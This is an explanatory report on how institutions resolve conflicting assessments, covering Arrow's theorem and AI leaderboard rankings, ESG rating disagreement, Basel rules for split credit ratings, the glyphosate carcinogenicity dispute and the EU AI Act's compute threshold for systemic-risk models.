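List and Pettit proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts any combination of individually consistent judgements, gives every evaluator equal standing, and treats every question the same way, so that the group's answer to a question depends only on the evaluators' answers to it.

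An institution therefore has to give something up. It can let a lead evaluator decide, which means evaluators no longer have equal standing, or it can vote on the conditions and deduce the conclusion, which means the questions are no longer treated alike.

Another option is to require a larger majority, but this may leave questions unanswered. List and Pettit's result guarantees consistent answers to three linked questions if each answer needs the support of more than two-thirds of the group. With three evaluators, this means all three must agree, and those in the example don't all agree on any question. Whether the model goes on sale then depends on what the regulator does when it has no verdict.

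The problem does not arise if the evaluators differ only in strictness. If C had denied both conditions, A would be the strictest evaluator, C the most lenient and B in between, and B's consistent answers would win all three votes. The original panel cannot be ordered this way, because B is stricter than C about the capability but more lenient about the safeguards.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

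Leaderboards face a related problem when they combine rankings of AI models on several metrics. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates and two voters, no method of combining their rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of rankings and always produces one coherent ranking.
- If every voter ranks one candidate above another, so does the final ranking.
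- No single voter's ranking always prevails.
- The order of two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two against each other.

For a leaderboard, the candidates are AI models and the voters are metrics. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses a real example to show how the most obvious method fails. The example takes results on multiple-choice questions about formal logic from HELM, a suite of language-model tests. Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better.

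| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Majority voting across metrics can produce a cycle with no winner. For example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects they searched.

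Many leaderboards avoid circular rankings by averaging each model's ranks or counting how often it beats the others. The order of two models can then depend on which other models are on the list. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with three models and nine tasks in which the top two tie with ten wins each. Adding a fourth model puts one of them ahead by 19 wins to 16, although neither model's results have changed. The added model is worse than the new leader on every task, so a developer could gain first place by entering an inferior version of its own model.

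This also happens with real data. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on world history questions by their average rank for accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others but faster than Claude. GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude dropped to fifth. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

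Arrow's theorem applies less widely than these examples may suggest. It doesn't apply when an institution is comparing only two models or deciding whether to approve a single one. It also concerns rules that have to work for every possible set of rankings, while real metrics often agree. Across the combinations of models and metrics that Gordienko and colleagues tested, majority voting gave a coherent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The ranking was always coherent with three accuracy metrics, and in 81% of cases with one accuracy metric and two measures of speed or length.

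Majority voting therefore works best when the metrics measure much the same thing and there is little conflict to resolve. For harder cases, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model beats every other in head-to-head votes. If none does, the institution can draw up a shortlist of models that each beat every model outside it, then choose from the shortlist according to its priorities. In the formal logic example, the shortlist contains all three models, so the choice depends entirely on those priorities.

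### When scores are comparable numbers

Rankings leave out how large the differences are. GPT-4's 16-point lead over Qwen1.5 in accuracy counts the same as a one-point lead would. Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that discard this information.

People have long disagreed about whether anyone may use comparisons of different people's welfare. Arrow thought these comparisons had no meaning. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a planner could be justified in using comparable measurements of welfare as well as rankings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

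Comparing AI systems across metrics requires a common unit. Suppose a business loses $1 for each wrong answer and *c* dollars for each second of waiting, and does not care about length. A question then costs an average of 0.35 + 0.49*c* dollars with GPT-4 and 0.51 + 0.32*c* dollars with Qwen1.5. GPT-4 is cheaper if a second of waiting costs less than about 94 cents, and Qwen1.5 is cheaper above that. GPT-3.5 is slower and less accurate than Qwen1.5, so it costs more than Qwen1.5 whatever the value of *c*.

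If each second of delay has a fixed price, the ranking of models cannot be circular, because each model has one total cost, and adding a model does not change the others' totals. The conflict between speed and accuracy becomes a disagreement about that price, which a business can estimate from its own accounts. A regulator weighing harmful answers against wrongful refusals has no such accounts, and the weights in its average will determine how many wrongful refusals count as much as one harmful answer, whether or not anyone has defended those weights.

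### How weights and scales reverse a ranking

Suppose Model X refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while Model Y refuses 90% and answers 88%. Here are four defensible ways to combine the scores.

| Method | Model X | Model Y | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 87.5 | 89.0 | Y |
| Average with 70% of the weight on refusing harmful requests | 90.5 | 89.4 | X |
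| Equal weights after rescaling both metrics | 83.3 | 71.7 | X |
| The same rescaling after another model joins | 83.3 | 92.5 | Y |

The first reversal comes from the weights. X leads whenever refusing harmful requests gets more than about 62% of the weight.

The other reversals come from how the metrics are scaled. Index designers often give the worst model on each metric 0 points and the best 100, so that they can average metrics with different units. Suppose the models in the comparison refuse between 85% and 95% of harmful requests and answer between 60% and 90% of harmless ones. Rescaling stretches both the 10-point range and the 30-point range to 100 points, so a percentage point on refusals now counts three times as much as a percentage point on answers. X moves into first place, even though the weights are still nominally equal.

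Adding a model that refuses only 35% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones widens the range for refusals to 60 points, so each point counts for less and Y returns to first place. Even with numerical scores, an irrelevant model can change the ranking if the scale depends on which models are compared. A fixed scale would avoid this, but someone still has to choose the fixed points.

An institution can at least publish the separate scores and the weight at which the ranking changes. If everyone involved would put more than 62% of the weight on refusing harmful requests, they can agree on X without agreeing on an exact weight.

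### Diverse benchmarks have fragile rankings

Zhang and Hardt measured how easily such changes disturb the overall rankings in real multi-task benchmarks. They scored each benchmark's diversity, or how much its tasks disagree about the order of the models, from 0 (complete agreement) to 1 (unrelated rankings). They then searched for the change that would most disturb the overall ranking without altering the models' order on any task.

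In seven benchmarks that average numerical scores, some of a task's correct answers were replaced with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task and so has the same effect as giving it less weight. The more diverse benchmarks were much less stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and the share of model pairs that could change order. In SuperGLUE, whose tasks mostly agree (diversity 0.13), the largest move by any model was a third of the leaderboard's length. In OpenLLM (diversity 0.82), one model moved 86% of the length, or about 85 places out of 100.

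These are worst cases. The search could randomise up to 99% of a task's answers, which almost removes the task from the average. But a model in OpenLLM could still move about 45 places when every task kept at least half of its correct answers.

In 11 benchmarks that combine rankings, Zhang and Hardt instead added weaker models to a list of the strongest ones. The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, and missing results made diversity harder to estimate. Seven of the benchmarks covered only 26 image-generating models, so the list of the top fifth contained about five, and moving half the length of that list means moving two places.

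A single ranking is therefore least dependable when it combines the diverse tests a regulator needs to catch different dangers. *BenchBench* (2024), software from Social Foundations of Computation, lets designers measure both diversity and stability before they publish a leaderboard.

### What sustainability ratings suggest about AI indexes

Research on corporate sustainability ratings suggests that agreeing on weights would do little to reconcile published indexes that disagree. These ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, and investors use them to choose shares. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, whereas credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99.

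Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and labour practices. They estimated how much weight each agency gave each category, and could reproduce the original ratings closely. This let them divide the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases |
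| Scope | 38% | One agency counts lobbying, another leaves it out |
| Weights | 6% | Both count lobbying, but one gives it more importance |

Berg and colleagues conclude that "adjusting weights will achieve little". The agencies had different priorities: none of KLD's three most important categories was among the top three for Moody's ESG. But the agencies' scores for the same company in the same category differed so much that most of the disagreement would have remained even with the same weights. On lobbying, the scores from Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG were negatively correlated.

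This is compatible with the reversal between Models X and Y, where the weights decided the order because both rankings used the same scores and the models were close. Indexes built by different organisations seldom start from the same scores.

The 6% attributed to weights understates how much of the disagreement depends on judgements of importance. Leaving a category out resembles giving it a weight of zero, but the study counts that as scope. Scope and weights together account for 44% of the disagreement. However, if one agency never collected the data for a category, changing a weight can't fix the difference in scope. With another statistical method, measurement and scope were about equally important and weights still mattered little, so the split between measurement and scope is less certain than the small role of weights.

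The percentages are based on companies in 2014 and do not transfer directly to AI, but the same method could show where two AI safety indexes disagree. Both might have a category called "resistance to misuse", which one index measures by the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the other by how long experts need to get past its safeguards. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other, and no choice of weights would make the two category scores agree. The designers would first have to decide which measure supports the claim they want to make.

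Averaging the indexes is not safe either. Berg and colleagues found that an agency which scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others, an effect that explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. This may be because analysts specialise in companies, so their general impression of a company influences every score. Such errors do not cancel out as random ones would. An AI index could have the same weakness if one reviewer grades everything about a developer. Assigning reviewers to categories instead would be a simple precaution.

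Berg and colleagues recommend that regulators set common rules on what companies disclose and a common list of categories to which rating agencies must match their data. Users could then see where two ratings differ and replace one agency's measurement with another's. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings themselves, because that would fix an imperfect measure in place, invite companies to manipulate it and discourage improvements. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to publish comparable test results in agreed categories while leaving evaluators free to combine them differently. Evaluators would still reach conflicting verdicts, so the regulator would need a separate rule for deciding which one to act on.

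## Tie-breaking rules in finance and chemical safety

Bank regulators have long had a written rule for conflicting credit ratings. Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay, and two agencies often grade the same borrower differently. The difference matters because a rating can determine how much capital a bank needs behind a loan. Capital is money, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

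The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, links each grade to a risk weight. For each loan, a bank needs capital of at least 8% of the loan amount multiplied by the risk weight. A $100 million loan requires $1.6 million of capital at a risk weight of 20%, $4 million at 50% and $8 million at 100%.

### Split credit ratings

The rule for conflicting ratings, in the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, depends on how many there are:

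- *One rating.* The bank uses it.
- *Two ratings with different risk weights.* The bank applies the higher weight.
- *Three or more ratings.* The bank takes the two lowest risk weights and applies the higher of those two.

| Risk weights from the ratings | The two lowest | Weight that applies | Capital for a $100 million loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 100% | 50%, 100% | 100% | $8 million |
| 50%, 100%, 100% | 50%, 100% | 100% | $8 million |
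| 20%, 50%, 100% | 20%, 50% | 50% | $4 million |
| 20%, 20%, 100% | 20%, 20% | 20% | $1.6 million |

The first three rows show what happens when a third agency joins a split between 50% and 100%. If it agrees with the stricter agency, the capital requirement stays the same. If it gives a weight of 20%, the requirement halves. A third rating can lower the requirement but never raise it.

With two ratings this is an any-trigger rule, and with three it is a two-out-of-three vote. With more ratings it becomes lenient, because two favourable ratings are enough regardless of how many are unfavourable. If independent safety tests each catch 80% of dangerous AI systems, as in the earlier example, the same rule would catch 96% with two tests but only 74% with five. The rule is therefore safe to copy only where the number of assessors stays small.

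Banks must pick their rating agencies and use them consistently, rather than choosing ratings loan by loan. Supervisors recognise only agencies that meet criteria such as independence and a tested method. These conditions restrain the bank but not the borrower, who usually pays for the rating and can order another one.

American insurers follow a similar rule. In 2004 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the state insurance regulators, decided that insurers could rely on agency ratings for most rated bonds instead of submitting them for its own assessment. FIS, a financial software company, describes the rule as the lowest of two ratings or the second-lowest of three. The result is the same as under Basel with two or three ratings, but could differ with four. If the risk weights were 20%, 20%, 50% and 100%, the Basel rule would give 20%, while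 the second-lowest rating would correspond to 50%. There were three recognised agencies when the insurance rule began, and there are now nine.

The NAIC has since added a check on the agencies. In August 2024 one of its committees voted to let staff challenge ratings that look too optimistic, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Committee Adopts New Procedures Allowing Discretion on Rated Securities*. Staff first ask for documents and make their own assessment. An NAIC issue brief explains that they can seek to remove a rating from the automatic process only if it differs from their own grade by at least three notches, the distance between BBB and BB. The procedure was expected to take effect in 2026, according to JD Supra's *Private Credit Fund Investments*. The wide margin prevents staff from reopening small disagreements, which would defeat the purpose of an automatic rule.

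American banks no longer use the Basel rule for split ratings. After the 2008 financial crisis, in which highly rated mortgage securities collapsed, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies, but not state insurance regulators, to remove credit ratings from their regulations. Under Basel's separate method for countries that bar ratings, banks grade some borrowers themselves against set criteria. The EU still allows ratings and applies the Basel rule when they conflict.

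### When borrowers buy a third rating

*Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) tested whether a third rating brings new information or mainly gets borrowers past the threshold, using American corporate bonds between 2000 and 2008. Moody's and S&P rated nearly all the large bonds, and Fitch usually supplied any third rating.

The most important threshold separates investment-grade bonds from riskier "high-yield" ones. Many funds are allowed to hold few or no bonds below it, and a US life insurer needed more than three times as much reserve capital for a bond rated BB as for one rated BBB. If Moody's and S&P disagreed about which side of the threshold a bond belonged on, it counted as high-yield unless Fitch rated it investment grade.

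Bonds in that position were about twice as likely to get a Fitch rating as otherwise similar bonds. Disagreement between Moody's and S&P elsewhere on the scale had no such effect, even though uncertainty about the borrower would have been just as good a reason to seek another opinion there. When Fitch rated a bond that was split at the line, its rating improved the bond's regulatory grade about 85% of the time, compared with about 65% for splits in general.

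A favourable Fitch rating was worth paying for when a bond's classification depended on it. For these bonds, the gap in yields between a favourable and an unfavourable verdict was about 0.41 percentage points, or about $2 million a year on $500 million of borrowing. Investors barely reacted to new Fitch ratings on bonds away from the classification boundary.

Adding Fitch's rating to Moody's or S&P's also did not improve forecasts of default over the next year. On a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is perfect prediction, Moody's scored 77.9%, S&P 76.5% and Fitch 71.8%. Bongaerts and his co-authors conclude that companies bought third ratings mainly to satisfy regulations. They also found that Fitch was more generous near the investment-grade line than elsewhere, which suggests some rating shopping.

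Companies chose whether to buy a third rating, so those that bought one may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not observe. But if weaker companies had been much more likely to buy one, investors should have reacted badly to the purchase itself, and in the main sample they did not.

Under this tie-breaker, the borrower decided whether to order the third rating and could expect a lenient result. An AI regulator could copy the two-out-of-three rule but avoid this weakness by choosing the third evaluator itself and requiring a third verdict whenever the first two conflict.

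### Two capital requirements at once

Large banks also face conflicting metrics, and regulators have chosen not to resolve the conflict. One capital requirement depends on risk weights, and the other, the leverage ratio, does not take risk into account. A bank has to satisfy both, so the stricter one determines how much capital it needs.

Under the Basel rules, a bank's Tier 1 capital (the kind that best absorbs losses) must be at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets and at least 3% of its total exposure, which is roughly its assets plus commitments such as unused credit lines. Buffers are added to both minimums.

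Many large banks are allowed to estimate their own risk weights with internal models. The output floor limits how far this can reduce their required capital by keeping a bank's total risk-weighted assets at or above 72.5% of what the standard method would give. The table shows three imaginary banks, each with a total exposure of €100 billion.

| € billion | Mortgage bank | Business lender with cautious models | Business lender with optimistic models |
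|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets, standard method | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Risk-weighted assets, own models | 20 | 70 | 45 |
| Output floor (72.5% of the standard figure) | 29 | 58 | 58 |
| Capital required by own models (6%) | 1.20 | 4.20 | 2.70 |
| Capital required by the output floor (6%) | 1.74 | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| Capital required by the leverage ratio (3%) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Capital the bank needs | 3.00 | 4.20 | 3.48 |

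A different metric sets each bank's requirement. For the mortgage bank, whose assets look very safe, it is the leverage ratio. For the cautious lender, it is the bank's own models, and for the optimistic lender, it is the output floor, which overrides the bank's models.

The case for risk weights is that a loan to a struggling company is riskier than a government bond. Under a leverage ratio alone, both require the same capital, so a bank at its limit could replace the bond with the loan and earn more interest without adding capital. The case for the leverage ratio is that risk weights can be badly wrong, and banks that estimate their own weights profit when the estimates are low. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012) that simple measures can work better when risks are hard to model. Among about 100 large banks, leverage at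 the end of 2006 predicted which ones would fail better than risk-weighted capital did.

Each metric covers the other's weaknesses, which is a good reason to keep both. The arrangement works because more capital always helps a bank meet both requirements. With fairness metrics and chatbot refusal rates, however, improving one score can worsen another. The rule "the stricter metric wins" is therefore clear only when one action, such as adding capital or strengthening security, can satisfy every metric.

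The EU has required a leverage ratio of 3% since June 2021. Its output floor began at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with some concessions until the end of 2032. At 55%, the optimistic lender's floor is €44 billion, just below its own estimate of €45 billion. For now, the leverage ratio would therefore set its requirement, at €3 billion instead of €3.48 billion.

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act makes the standard capital requirement a minimum for banks that also use their own models, so a model can raise a bank's risk-based minimum but not lower it. Regulators proposed in 2023 to stop using banks' models for credit risk, but that version of the plan never took effect.

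In November 2025, US regulators reduced the extra leverage requirement for the largest banks. When the leverage ratio is stricter than the risk-weighted requirement, it discourages banks from holding and trading US government bonds, because these count as much toward the limit as risky loans do. The regulators wanted the leverage ratio to be a backstop that rarely determines how much capital a bank needs. Critics feared that banks would be less able to absorb losses that the risk weights did not reflect.

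### Why agencies disagree about glyphosate

Agencies that assess chemicals face a harder version of the problem, because the decision is often whether a product may be sold at all. In 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, as probably carcinogenic to humans. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) all reached the opposite conclusion.

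| Agency | Verdict | Evidence it considered |
|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Probably carcinogenic to humans | Published studies and public reports, on glyphosate and on commercial weedkillers |
| EFSA, 2015 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans | Published studies and unpublished company studies, mainly on glyphosate itself |
| ECHA, 2017 and 2022 | No classification as a carcinogen | Published studies and unpublished company studies |
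| EPA, 2017 | Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans | Published studies and unpublished company studies |

A common explanation is that the agencies answered different questions. IARC assesses hazard, or whether something can cause cancer under some conditions. Its categories describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger, which is why processed meat is in the same top category as tobacco. Regulators also assess risk, or how likely harm is at the doses people receive. A substance can be a hazard and still pose very little risk, so both verdicts could be right.

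But this explains only part of the disagreement. ECHA's classifications also concern hazard, and EFSA used the word "hazard" in its conclusion. These agencies and IARC disagreed about what the evidence shows as well as how much exposure matters.

Some of that disagreement comes from the choice of studies. IARC uses only evidence that outsiders can examine. Companies seeking approval must also give regulators detailed studies, which provide more data but are harder for independent scientists to check. EU approval of an active substance focuses on that substance, but commercial weedkillers contain other ingredients that may affect their toxicity.

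The same studies can lead to different verdicts. In 2019 a team led by Luoping Zhang combined six studies of people and found that those with the heaviest exposure had a 41% higher risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. EPA (2020) pointed out in a memo that it had already weighed the same six studies. Zhang's team had concentrated on the most exposed groups, where an effect should be easiest to see, because combining everyone who had ever used the product would have diluted any effect.

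About 2% of Americans develop this cancer during their lives. If glyphosate caused a 41% increase, about 2.8% of the most heavily exposed people would develop it, or eight extra cases per 1,000 people. The estimate does not apply to people who encounter only traces in food, because their exposure is far lower. The same agency could therefore need to give farm workers and shoppers different answers.

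The dispute continues despite newer evidence. EHN's *New study links common weed killer glyphosate to several cancers* reports that a two-year study of more than 1,000 rats found more tumours even at the lowest dose, which is within the range regulators consider safe. If that result holds up, regulators will not be able to defend their verdict just by distinguishing hazard from risk.

In November 2026, scientists at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) released draft reviews of earlier human and animal studies of glyphosate. *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol* (Quraishi, Arroyave and colleagues, 2026) shows that the project was a hazard assessment, like IARC's. The NIEHS team found a positive association with cancers of the blood and lymphatic system, and concluded that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen". Truthout's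 *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* reports that the team also noted that the effects were generally small and did not appear in every study.

Critics replied within days. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) argues that the reviews contain no new data and that the existing data do not support much of a link. The first point is correct, though a careful review can still show that an agency weighed old studies badly. The NIEHS scientists answer the concern about small effects by noting that almost everyone has some exposure, so even a slight increase in risk could cause many cancers.

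### How governments and courts chose

California adopted something close to an any-trigger rule. State law requires warnings about listed carcinogens, and an IARC classification can be enough to put a substance on the list. The state listed glyphosate in 2017, but federal courts blocked the warning because the state could not force companies to present a disputed claim as settled. The rule determined which verdict officials followed, but it gave them no suitable way to convey that other agencies disagreed.

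EU law gives priority to the hazard classification of its own agency, ECHA. A pesticide ingredient in one of the two highest categories for carcinogens generally cannot be approved unless human exposure is negligible. If ECHA had classified glyphosate this way, a favourable result in the ordinary risk assessment would not have been enough for approval. An IARC classification does not automatically restrict approval in this way.

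When glyphosate's approval came up for renewal in 2023, EU member states did not reach the required majority for or against. The decision passed to the European Commission, which relied on EFSA and ECHA and renewed the approval until 2033. The Commission had earlier cited similar grounds when it rejected a citizens' petition for a ban.

Campaigners argued that glyphosate's renewal violated the precautionary principle in EU law, which broadly allows authorities to act before science has proved a danger. On 4 November 2026 the EU's General Court dismissed a case brought by Antidote Europe. European Law Blog's *A Toxic Relationship?* explains that challengers must produce evidence that raises substantial doubts about the Commission's assessment, and that the Commission did not think IARC's classification alone did so. The court's review was narrow and did not settle whether glyphosate is safe.

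A company seeking approval therefore has to show that its product meets the safety standard, but once the Commission has approved it, the burden of proof shifts to opponents, who have to show that the approval was flawed. This resembles a rebuttable presumption, which the EU AI Act uses for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. A rule that is precautionary before approval can become permissive afterwards.

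Delay can also decide the outcome. The Commission routinely extended expired pesticide approvals while assessments ran late, so an unfinished assessment kept a pesticide approved, as a favourable one would have. In November 2025 the General Court ruled against this practice. According to Aurelia Stiftung, the German foundation that brought the case, the Commission must consider whether the manufacturer helped cause the delay by supplying data late. Gabot's *Glyphosat* (2026) reports that the foundation sued again in September 2026 because the Commission had not made a new decision.

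In the United States, the conflict reached juries before the EPA had finished reviewing the evidence. John Durnell developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma after about 20 years of using Roundup. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not put a cancer warning on the label. Monsanto argued that federal law required it to use the label the EPA had approved, which had no such warning.

On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for Monsanto. Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* explains that the federal pesticide statute bars states from adding to federal labelling requirements, and that the majority treated the approved label as one of those requirements. The justices decided only whose verdict governs the label and left open whether glyphosate causes cancer.

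Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, argued that the real federal requirement is the ban on misleading labels. Under the statute, EPA approval is no defence against a later charge of violating the statute, so in their view a state could enforce a matching duty to warn. The majority thought that companies' reporting duties, EPA monitoring and public petitions would be enough to keep labels up to date.

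Making one agency's verdict decisive gives companies a single standard to follow, but it also removes a way to catch that agency's mistakes. This matters for glyphosate because a federal appeals court had already thrown out the human-health part of an EPA decision on the chemical in 2022 and ordered a new analysis, which the EPA was still working on in early December 2026.

Litigants have settled Roundup claims without a scientific answer. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, earlier agreed to pay more than $10 billion to settle such claims. On 20 November 2026 a Missouri court approved a further settlement of $7.25 billion, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Court Approves Second Roundup® (Glyphosate) Settlement* (2026). In the first trial after the Supreme Court's ruling, plaintiffs relied on other claims, such as defective design, and lost.

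US officials also disagree with each other about glyphosate. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has called it an environmental toxin that contributes to chronic disease, while the EPA has resisted describing it as harmful, as Axios' *Supreme Court blocks lawsuits over chemical risks* (2026) reports. In September the EPA and the health department, which includes NIEHS, agreed to share research. The EPA kept sole authority over the decision and may weigh the health department's findings as it sees fit, according to National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026). If the two still disagree, the EPA's view will prevail.

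### The argument over precautionary defaults

The best argument for defaulting to the verdict of danger when two credible assessments conflict is that some harms are irreversible. If a low rating proves mistaken, a bank can still use the extra capital it held, but nobody can undo a cancer caused by a chemical wrongly judged safe.

A second argument concerns incentives. A pesticide company can pay for another study much more easily than a farm worker can. If the product stays on sale during a dispute, the company has little reason to resolve the uncertainty and can even benefit from delay, as the EU's automatic extensions show. Restricting the product by default gives the company a reason to find out more, but also a reason to present the results favourably.

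The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle cannot guide decisions, because restrictions create risks too. If farmers lost glyphosate, some might switch to more toxic weedkillers, and others might plough more and lose soil. A principle that forbids any action with a serious possible danger would forbid both banning glyphosate and continuing to use it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice vivid or new dangers and forget the ones that a restriction would cause.

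The objection is convincing against a rule that counts only the harms of inaction, but it does not rule out a precautionary default that an institution has adopted after counting the harms of both action and inaction. In the earlier example of two equally good tests and 1,000 AI systems, restricting the disputed systems was worthwhile if a miss was more than about 5.1 times as harmful as a false alarm. Suppose a miss would cause 20 deaths on average. The regulator should restrict the systems if each needless restriction would cause two deaths, for instance by delaying medical research, because the ratio would be ten, but not if it would cause five, because the ratio would be only four.

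Sunstein himself accepts a limited form of precaution for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators consider what the precaution costs and what dangers it creates. This supports a precautionary default more strongly for AI that might help someone cause a pandemic than for a hiring tool with a small gap between groups. Wrongly rejecting the hiring tool could also bring back human recruiters whose decisions are less fair.

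How cautious the default should be also depends on the kind of restriction. Under the Basel rule, a false alarm on a $100 million loan means the bank must hold a few million dollars of extra capital, and only until the ratings change. Regulators can default to caution when mistakes are that cheap. Banning a widely used weedkiller is far more expensive, so defaulting to caution there requires much better evidence. But protective equipment for farm workers would reduce the heaviest exposures at a cost that could be justified even if IARC turned out to be wrong.

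## Computing power and capability tests in AI law

Legislators also need a default for AI models that nobody has tested yet, and several laws base it on training compute. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas capability tests need a working model, take longer and can be hard to interpret, as the biology studies showed. However, compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, which is what legislators care about.

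A common approximation for language models is

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model is trained on. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Austria's telecoms regulator arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

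The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe compute as an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one at present, partly because it combines a model's size and its training data in one number. A compute threshold can wrongly flag a model that only transcribes speech if a company used a great deal of compute to train it. It can also miss a small model trained on unusually good data, which may be far more capable than one would expect from its compute.

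### How the EU classifies a model

The EU AI Act has a special class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm across the EU. Providers, the companies that put such models on the market, must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. These duties are separate from the accuracy requirement for high-risk systems.

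*Article 51* of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The same classification applies if the Commission decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

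Providers must estimate a model's compute before the main training run. If they expect to cross the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, so it may learn about a model months before anyone can test it. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep counting compute, because the Commission treats any further training by the same company as part of the same model.

A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof, and under the guidelines its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The evidence should include benchmark results, or forecast results if training is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, size, training data and expected use of tools. It considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold.

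Safeguards do not count as grounds for an exception. If they did, a provider could use its safeguards to escape the duty to maintain them. Filing arguments for an exception does not suspend the provider's duties. They end only when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the arguments. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but it has to justify the designation. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high market impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The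 provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give reasons that have arisen since the designation.

The literal text of Article 51 also covers a small model with high-impact capabilities that the European Commission has not designated. But the Commission says in its published FAQ that it does not expect providers of models trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to notify it or take on the extra duties unless it has designated the model. The table shows the practical result.

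| Training compute | Capabilities match the most advanced models | Capabilities are well behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Extra duties apply | Extra duties apply until the Commission accepts the provider's evidence |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or less | No extra duties until the Commission designates the model | No extra duties |

In both kinds of conflict, the verdict based on computing power stands until someone acts. The provider of a large but weak model has the evidence and a reason to present it. If a model is small but capable, the Commission has to notice it and build a case, and the provider gains nothing by helping. The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

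### What has happened so far

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed public case of a provider successfully rebutting the presumption or of the Commission designating a smaller model. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date (European Commission, *Article 52*), so such decisions should eventually become visible.

In February 2026 the Commission put off work on the criteria for designating models in favour of other priorities, according to an internal document described by Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. It gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about safety and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of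 EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

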